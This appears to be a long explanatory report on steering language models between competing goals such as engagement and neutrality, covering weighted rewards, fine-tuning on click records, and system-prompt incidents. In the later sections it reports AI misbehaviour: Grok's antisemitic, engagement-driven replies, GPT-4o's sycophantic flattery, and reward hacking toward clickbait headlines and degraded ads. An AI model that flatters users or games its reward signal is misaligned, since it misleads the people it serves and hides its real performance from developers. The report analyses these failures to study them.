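Draft B, the balanced draft, is on the Pareto front but never has the highest weighted sum. It beats A only when the engagement weight is below 43%, and it beats C only when that weight is above 57%. If an editor raised the engagement weight from 49% to 51%, the top-scoring draft would change from the most neutral to the most engaging.

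Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the geometry in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. On a chart of the two scores, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means sliding that line outward until it touches the last available draft. If the front has a dent, that last draft can lie on either side of it but never inside it.

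In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the jump less abrupt. If the three drafts start out equally likely and β is 1, the ideal trained model would still write B, the balanced draft, 23% of the time at 50/50. The editor would usually get A or C.

Averaging can also hide the dent. A model that wrote A half the time and C the other half would average 5.5 on both objectives, which is better than B, even though none of its articles would be balanced. These methods train and test models on averages, so they could easily miss this problem.

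Weighted sums can be misleading even when the trade-off curve has no dent. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. Suppose he has time to collect ten items, and the weights are 60% for wood and 40% for fish. Ten pieces of wood give a weighted sum of 6.0, while six pieces of wood and four fish give 5.2. Gathering only wood therefore scores highest, although many people would read "60% wood, 40% fish" as a request for a six-to-four mix. In the simulation, ordinary training on weighted sums mostly favoured one objective, while MOC came much closer to the requested mix because of its extra penalty.

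*Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026) takes this distinction further by treating the user's requested trade-off and the training weight as separate numbers. The user specifies the desired result, and the method searches for a training weight that produces it. This is probably closer to what an editor means by 70/30, but the proof that exactly one such weight exists assumes a well-behaved Pareto front.

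Lu and colleagues instead change the weights during training. On maths problems, this gave better combinations of accuracy, brevity and clarity than fixed weights. But the version that changes the weights themselves is for cases where nobody has specified a balance, so it wouldn't help an editor who wants a particular one. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability* calls the problem of dents the "geometric gap". In its tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, fixing only this gap or only the optimization gap was not enough.

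### Which objectives need an adjustable weight

Some pairs of objectives conflict so little that a model can improve on both at once. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two ways to predict this before training. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of answer pairs for which the two objectives favour different answers. The second, the score correlation, shows whether the starting model's answers that score well on one objective also score well on the other.

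They used MODPO to train models of about 7 billion parameters, always pairing helpfulness with a second objective. People rated the answers for the first five rows of the table, and GPT-4 rated those for the last three.

| Second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | all |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | all |
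| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | one |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | none |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | none |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | none |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | none |

The predictions worked well for the human ratings. Correctness and helpfulness rarely conflicted, and training improved both at every weight. Brevity usually conflicted with helpfulness, and changing the weight clearly traded one for the other.

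The predictions failed for the GPT-4 ratings. Both objectives should have improved, given their high correlations, but the second always got worse. This was partly because the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging almost 1,000 words. When the team limited repetition, the answers became less than half as long, and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the answers were better or the reward model just gave repetition lower scores. Either way, an apparent conflict between two objectives may come from a flaw in the models' writing or its scoring.

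An editor could easily run both checks on existing articles. Engagement and neutrality would probably have a high conflict rate, since the livelier rewrites in the newspaper study were usually more polarizing. But the editor shouldn't train only on pairs where the objectives agree, because *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) shows in an example that this misses large parts of the Pareto front.

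When objectives barely conflict, a model whose output hardly changes with the weights may be behaving correctly. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models for summaries, one for overall quality and one for faithfulness to the original. Their rankings were almost independent, and MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries at every weight. Even models trained separately for each weight differed only slightly.

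### Reaching new weights with existing models

A publisher that already has models for a few balances might not need to train another. It could use the model with the nearest weight, or merge two by averaging their parameters. To get a 30% weight, for example, it could average the models for 20% and 40%.

Tsoi and Dönmez compared these shortcuts with models trained directly for five splits of the weight between helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average difference from the directly trained model in reward-model points, excluding the 50/50 split.

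| Method | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbouring models | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging was the most accurate overall, mainly because it came much closer on harmlessness. But it was far off on helpfulness at the 90% target, and choosing the nearest model did worst at the 10% target. The team trained each model only once and tested merging only at midpoints, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

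Wang and colleagues proved that merging models trained on single objectives can work almost perfectly when the best behaviour for each objective is similar, but can fail when it isn't. Merging is therefore least dependable when the objectives conflict, which is also when an editor is most likely to need an adjustable weight. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training a model directly if its exact behaviour at a particular weight matters.

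## Field experiments with organisations' own data

A general-purpose model usually hasn't seen a company's records of which texts its readers clicked on or which emails led to sales. Training on such records can raise clicks, by about 7% in the largest field trial, but it can also make the writing more sensational. These trials provide little evidence about trade-offs, because each optimised a single outcome and few compared a trained model with a prompted one. The newspaper study by Cheng and colleagues didn't test the value of such records either, because its training labels came from another language model.

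### Facebook ads

Meta, which owns Facebook, has a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's early models, which were versions of Llama 2 Chat 7B fine-tuned to imitate rewrites by contractors or a larger language model. The team, all current or former Meta employees, then trained a version called AdLlama on how people had responded to past ads.

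Advertisers had often tested several texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and target audience fixed. The team turned these records into about 7 million preference pairs, treating the text with the higher click-through rate (the share of showings that led to a click) as the preferred one. They used the pairs to train a reward model, then applied reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and an extra penalty for length.

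The reward model picked the better of two unseen texts only about 57% of the time. Some of its errors may come from noise in the data. Each text had at least 2,000 showings, but at a click rate of 3%, the standard error for 2,000 showings is about 0.4 percentage points, and many pairs probably differed by less than that. A weak signal can still be useful when there are millions of examples.

In a ten-week experiment in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this increase. The estimated increase was 13% without adjusting for differences between advertisers.

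Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions. But the extra versions make the main result harder to interpret, because Meta's system shows the best-performing versions more often. Having more versions to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text was no better.

The comparison group used another fine-tuned model, so the trial measures what click records add to training by imitation, not how a prompted off-the-shelf model would have performed. AdLlama also had only one real objective, clicks. Jiang and colleagues say that balancing performance against creativity or an advertiser's preferred tone would require a multi-objective method.

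### Picking the best headline

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) compared prompting with training, but the models had to predict which headline would win, not write one. The data came from Upworthy, a US publisher that tested several headlines for each article between 2013 and 2015. They cover 17,681 tests, with an average of 4.4 headlines each and about 277 million showings in total. The table gives the share of tests in which each method picked the headline with the highest click rate.

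| Method | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | about the same as guessing |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, prompted with a few past examples | 38% to 40% |
| Linear regression on OpenAI text embeddings | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 46.9% |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. The regression was fitted to Upworthy's click records without changing the embedding model, and it did almost as well as the fine-tuned Llama. Most of the advantage over prompting therefore seems to come from the click records, whether or not they are used to fine-tune a language model.

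This suggests that a publisher could spend less by having an off-the-shelf model write several headlines and using a simple predictor, trained on the publisher's own records, to choose one. The study didn't test that combination. In the study, putting a few past examples in GPT-4's prompt raised accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Current models can take far more examples in a prompt and might gain more from them.

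Even the best method was wrong more than half the time, so Ye and colleagues combined predictions with live testing. Their algorithm, LOLA, treats each prediction as if it were data from earlier readers. Suppose the model predicts a 2% click rate, which LOLA counts as 20 clicks from 1,000 showings. If the headline then gets 10 clicks from 1,000 real showings, the combined estimate is 30 clicks from 2,000, or 1.5%. LOLA shows a headline more often if its estimate is high or still uncertain, and real clicks gradually outweigh the prediction.

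A standard A/B test shows versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. In simulations using the archived tests, LOLA got 8% to 9% more clicks than this method when there were few readers to test on, and 4% to 5% more with a larger audience. Nobody ran the algorithm on a live site for this study, and clicks were again the only objective.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* revisits the Upworthy data and also finds that models need human records. A language model's predictions gave the right difference between headlines only after calibration against real clicks, and only with certain statistical methods. The assumptions behind the calibration are also less plausible for headlines very different from past ones.

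### Marketing emails

In *Causal Alignment*, a 2024 preprint, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned language models on the results of past A/B tests of marketing emails. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), the resulting subject lines had a higher click rate than those written by people. The comparison was with human writers, so it doesn't show whether a good prompt would have worked as well.

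Early prompted models often did this task poorly. In a case study in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a company's ChatGPT subject lines got only 56% as many clicks as lines its users had written. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) says that prompting without examples typically doesn't produce engaging content, and describes fine-tuning on A/B tests as the standard solution.

But trials at Wine Access, an online wine retailer, suggest that prompting may have caught up. The company sends two newsletters a day to about 27,000 customers. Dubé (2025), in *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, says that off-the-shelf ChatGPT was "terrible" at writing them in December 2023, producing clichés, bad grammar and invented facts. The researchers therefore fine-tuned an open model on five years of the company's high-revenue newsletters. These didn't provide enough data, so the researchers added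 synthetic examples from GPT-4.

According to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, the first two trials used this fine-tuned model, while the third used Anthropic's Claude with a simple prompt. Each trial lasted two weeks and randomly assigned customers to newsletters written by the company's writers, by AI, or by AI with human editing. The table shows the projected difference in annual gross profit from using AI instead of the company's writers.

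| Trial | Model | Customers per group | AI alone | AI with human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Fine-tuned | 9,000 | −$196,000 | −$393,000 |
| September to October 2024 | Fine-tuned | about 8,270 | −$254,000 | +$46,000 |
| February to March 2025 | Claude, prompted | about 7,990 | +$278,000 | +$315,000 |

In the first trial, the writers' emails produced projected profits of $7.5 million a year, and the profits from the fine-tuned model's emails were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. For the wines in the newsletters, Claude's projected profits were about $5.5 million, compared with $5 million for the writers.

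The company never tested the fine-tuned model against Claude in the same trial, and Claude was a newer and stronger model, so these results can't separate the effect of prompting from that of a better model. They do show that an investment in fine-tuning can lose its value quickly. About 14 months after ChatGPT had seemed unusable, another model with a simple prompt could compete with professional writers.

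Other recent trials offer even less direct evidence. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven randomised experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform, with effects on sales ranging from zero to 16.3%. The experiments compared AI with the platform's existing practice, so they measure the value of adding AI rather than of fine-tuning it.

### Imitating a particular voice

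The best evidence that fine-tuning beats prompting comes from research on literary style, which is closer to brand voice than to clicks. A study summarised in infoDOCKET's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by AI and by expert human writers. When the AI relied on prompting alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, with odds ratios of 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for writing quality (values below 1 favour the human text).

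The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The odds ratios rose to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, so experts now preferred the AI text on both. The best AI detectors flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers attribute the change in preferences to the model losing habits such as frequent clichés.

An organisation with a large archive and a distinctive style might see a similar benefit. But the archive would teach the model how the organisation writes, not how readers respond. A newspaper that wanted lively, neutral articles in its own voice would still need separate data for liveliness and neutrality.

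### What clicks leave out

Training a model on one outcome can damage others. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, standard fine-tuning on headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also became more hyperbolic and used a narrower vocabulary. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a measure of success instead of achieving the goal the measure stands for.

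Meta had a similar problem when it trained AdLlama with reinforcement learning. The model's reward score kept rising, but its ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Because the score alone didn't show when to stop, the team used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model.

One remedy is to teach the model why a text works. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) proposed having a language model suggest hypotheses from past tests, such as that readers click when a headline leaves a question unanswered. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes a version in which a program keeps the hypotheses that improve the generated headlines, and those hypotheses then guide the fine-tuning. Human evaluators preferred the headlines from this method 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. Clickbait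 and hyperbole also fell, although the method didn't target either. Penalising clickbait directly didn't improve every measure at once.

These results suggest that engagement and restraint conflict less than they appear to under standard fine-tuning. But the method has no adjustable weight, so the results don't show whether an editor could choose a particular balance between the two.

Kevin Lee, a co-author of the email study, has unpublished work that directly measures such a trade-off, between engagement and safety in marketing text. He found that checking for consistency with a company's brand voice worked as a substitute for safety checks and took fewer resources, and that requiring this consistency during text generation improved the trade-off. This is the closest of these projects to the editor's problem, though it treats brand voice as a constraint rather than a goal with a percentage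 weight.

The Wine Access trials provide little evidence on secondary goals. Customers didn't complain about the AI emails, which suggests that the voice was acceptable, but many readers wouldn't complain about a dull or slightly odd newsletter. The trial registration, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (Dubé and Xu, 2025), states that human fact-checkers reviewed the newsletters in every group, so the sales figures can't show how many of the AI's errors would have reached customers without that check.

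### Collecting the data

Behavioural records are most useful when they come from randomised tests, which need many readers. Suppose a headline has a click rate of 3% and an editor wants to detect an increase to 3.3%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 53,000 showings of each headline. Upworthy's tests averaged about 3,600 showings per version, so many of them couldn't reliably identify small differences. Their value for training comes from combining thousands of tests, and a small publisher may not have that many.

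*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* points out that controlled experiments are expensive and can raise engineering, logistical and ethical problems. Records of past articles are much easier to get but can be misleading. If a newspaper used dramatic headlines mainly during elections, when more people read the news anyway, a model could wrongly learn that the headlines attracted the extra readers. The paper proposes a way to correct for such influences during fine-tuning. Standard corrections depend on whether the publisher recorded the influences that matter.

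To train a model on a trade-off, a newspaper would also need people or a judge model to label qualities that clicks and sales barely reflect, such as accuracy and political slant. It would then have to decide how much weight to give each quality, since its records can't determine how much engagement an editor should give up for neutrality.

### Costs and maintenance

Prompting is cheaper to start with, because it needs no training data and an editor can change the prompt in minutes. Including past examples in the prompt makes every request longer and usually more expensive. Fine-tuning takes more work at first, but a small trained model can be cheap to run. Which is cheaper overall depends on how much text the organisation produces and how often its goals change.

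Estimates of the AI's cost at Wine Access vary widely. Dubé's slides put it at $500 to $1,000 a year, compared with $375,000 for three writers. Chicago Booth Review reports savings of 90% with the fine-tuned model and 83% with Claude, which would leave annual costs of about $37,500 and $64,000. The slides list only a licence fee for the AI, so they probably leave out most of the staff time. Under either estimate, the saving comes mainly from employing fewer writers and is weak evidence of which method produces better text.

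A company also has to compare the cost with the value of the improvement. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes how Mercari, an online marketplace, asked whether a higher open rate would justify the cost of the model, since the value of an opened email depends on what the customer does next. Mercari considered both running an open model itself and paying for access to a commercial one.

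If a publisher switches its goal from clicks to subscriptions, it has to retrain a model fine-tuned on clicks with new data, whereas it can give a prompted model new instructions, although the model may not follow them precisely. Readers' tastes also change, and AdLlama learned from a fixed set of past ads. Jiang and colleagues say that repeated training on new results would help it adapt to trends.

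Replacing the base model also means repeating the fine-tuning, because changes to one model's parameters generally can't be transferred to another. But the data can be reused. A publisher that keeps its test results and preference pairs can train a newer model on them, or use them to check whether prompting that model now works well enough.

### Reproducibility and privacy

Some providers let customers avoid model updates by choosing a fixed version, but usually only until the provider retires it. The provider can also retire a fine-tuned model that runs on its computers. An organisation that downloads an open model can keep the same version indefinitely, whether it fine-tunes the model or only prompts it. In all these cases, a fixed set of test articles makes changes easier to notice.

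Privacy depends more on where the model runs than on the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting a hosted model sends the provider the text of each request, which may include unpublished articles or customer details. Fine-tuning a hosted model can mean uploading a large part of a company's archive. Ye and colleagues note that open models reduce this concern, since a company can run them on its own computers.

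One common objection to prompting is that the provider may train future models on what customers type. The contract determines whether this is allowed, and the terms for a business account can differ from those for a free chatbot. Before uploading confidential material, an organisation should check the terms for its own account, including how long the provider keeps the text.

Training a model on customers' behaviour doesn't necessarily require handing over their individual histories. Each preference pair for AdLlama needed only two ad texts and a record of which had the higher click rate. A newspaper could prepare its headline tests the same way and remove readers' identities before training.

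## What deployed chatbots show about balancing goals by system prompt

Companies that run public chatbots use system prompts to balance goals such as being engaging and being responsible, and a few lines can have a large effect. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed three lines in a system prompt for antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok. In April 2025, after a training change made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI used a new system prompt only as a stopgap while it withdrew the model. These cases are public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often system prompts balance goals well.

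### Grok in July 2025

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post to get a public reply. Late on July 7, 2025, a software update added old instructions to the prompt for these replies. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, as Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI switched off the replies.

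xAI looked for the cause using ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt to see how the output changes. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company blamed three lines. They told Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" for the sake of an engaging reply. They also made Grok reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. Musk's explanation was similar. He said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

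The added instructions also included one to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality". The prompt set both engagement and neutrality as goals without ranking them, and according to xAI, Grok prioritized engagement. Matching a user's tone is harmless in reply to a friendly post but dangerous in reply to an extremist one, so a company that tested the instruction only on ordinary posts could easily miss the problem.

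xAI deleted the added instructions, reorganised the code and tested Grok again on the posts that had triggered the offensive replies. It turned the replies back on that Saturday, July 12. The revised prompt told Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be trying to manipulate or provoke it, as The Decoder reported.

However, xAI had made other changes at about the same time. Over the July 4 weekend, it edited Grok's public system prompt to encourage well-supported but "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training, instructions and the material it gathered had all probably played a role. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. The computer scientist Talia Ringer suspected that the offensive posts came from an early release of that model, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI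 scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. If so, Ringer said, xAI would probably have to retrain it.

xAI maintained that the language model was not the cause, but outsiders couldn't check. The line about offending people doesn't appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI's statement also gave no figures from the ablations. On July 15, the company restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which suggests that it did not consider this permission the main cause.

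*The New York Times* ran a more controlled test of Grok's public prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. It used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt.

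By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Most of the answers that moved left were on social issues such as abortion. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the leftward shifts were probably side effects. A business version without the public prompts gave more neutral answers. The prompts had a large effect, but xAI had only loose control over it.

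### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and could encourage their anger or urge them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a model update to its training. The company uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

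OpenAI has not published the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight and user ratings get the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points overall, but if the main signal gets only 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Training can apply the weights correctly and still produce a bad balance if the developer chooses the wrong ones.

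OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It had no specific test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, clearly stated the goal of avoiding it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the result contradicted the Model Spec.

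Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new problems.

Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025) includes leaked wording from both prompts. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe". The new one asked it to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid "sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially said the old prompt had caused unintended effects and the company had found an "antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

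OpenAI gave no figures for how much the new prompt helped. The prompt may have reduced the flattery considerably, but training had made flattering answers more likely, and a prompt could only work against that tendency, while restoring the old model removed it. xAI traced Grok's problem to the prompt itself, so deleting the added lines could remove the cause.

xAI and OpenAI had both told their chatbots to match the user's tone. xAI blamed that instruction for its chatbot's behaviour, but OpenAI ruled it out as the cause in its own case. A suspicious phrase in a leaked prompt is therefore weak evidence of what caused a chatbot's behaviour.

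A prompt may be enough to fix a narrower problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views and followed them. Willison reported that on July 15, 2025, xAI added an instruction to base answers on "independent analysis". xAI said the searches had stopped, according to The Decoder.

### A length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a better-measured example of an unintended trade-off. On April 16, 2026, it added length limits to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, because the new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The prompt limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between actions to 25 words.

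Anthropic tested the limits in Claude Code's system prompt internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company removed the limits on April 20. An editor could similarly run a fixed set of articles through a prompt with and without each instruction.

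Anthropic had trouble finding the cause at first because two other changes had also affected Claude Code. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Outsiders had less information than Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported that one user still found the length instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced the fix.

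### Settings for effort, length and personality

Developers now offer settings for some common trade-offs, so users don't have to describe them in a prompt. One such setting, reasoning effort, controls how much work a model does before answering. More effort usually improves the answer but takes longer and costs more. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, has six levels, from "none" to "max".

Developers train models to respond to these levels, as Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. OpenAI says that one sentence in the system message sets the level in its open models from 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists variable-effort reasoning as part of their training. As with the weight-conditioned models trained to follow percentages, a short piece of text can set a trade-off in these models because training has given it a specific meaning.

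Someone still has to choose the level. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level from high to medium, because in its tests medium gave much shorter waits and only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, although most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision a month later.

Verbosity is a separate setting for the length and detail of an answer, with low, medium and high levels. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes it as a "hint" to the model. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends using it for "more consistent control" across requests and putting any task-specific requirements in the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say there whether the setting relies on special training or hidden instructions, and gives no measurements of the improvement in consistency.

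ChatGPT also has personality presets, such as Professional, Friendly and Cynical. They affect how it converses, but not necessarily the texts that users ask it to write. According to OpenAI, if a user requests an email or a social media post, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the instructions and context of that request instead. So an editor couldn't rely on a preset to set the tone of an article.

ChatGPT users can separately choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the lower warmth and enthusiasm settings as keeping "the same response length and completeness", an attempt to prevent side effects. The page gives a warmer and a less warm sample answer about preparing for a job interview. Both are 26 words long, but the less warm one is also more formal and gives partly different advice. These are only illustrations, but they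 show how hard it is to change warmth alone.

A chatbot's personality setting can combine a system prompt with training. ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" preset had a system prompt that called for playful language, and OpenAI also trained its models with a reward for that style. The reward accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the preset produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as without the preset.

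The habit also spread beyond the preset. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It then added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding assistant, to avoid irrelevant references to such creatures. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI was using a prompt to suppress a habit that came from training.

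### Advice on conflicting instructions

Current models can follow longer instructions, but conflicts between instructions still cause problems. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it can read. If those instructions are unclear or contradict each other, the model may stop before finishing the task. OpenAI recommends checking the files and stating which instructions take priority. If the model stops, users can ask it to quote the instruction responsible.

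In ChatGPT, a saved memory can weaken or override the chosen personality. A user who selects Quirky but has previously asked for serious answers may see little quirkiness. Instructions in the current conversation can also change the effect of the chosen personality.

OpenAI recommends stating each rule only once in prompts for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15%, though OpenAI cautions that results will vary. It also recommends replacing vague labels such as "friendly" with specific writing choices, such as when to acknowledge a problem or offer reassurance. The instruction "Be concise" can make answers too short, so OpenAI suggests listing what an answer must keep and what the model should cut first.

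This advice gives the model an order of priority, not a trade-off weight. In the first worked example, draft B scored 7 for both engagement and neutrality, while draft C scored 4 for engagement and 9 for neutrality. If neutrality always came first, the model should choose C, even though B scores three points higher on engagement and only two points lower on neutrality. Neither guide explains how to request a numerical balance such as 70/30.
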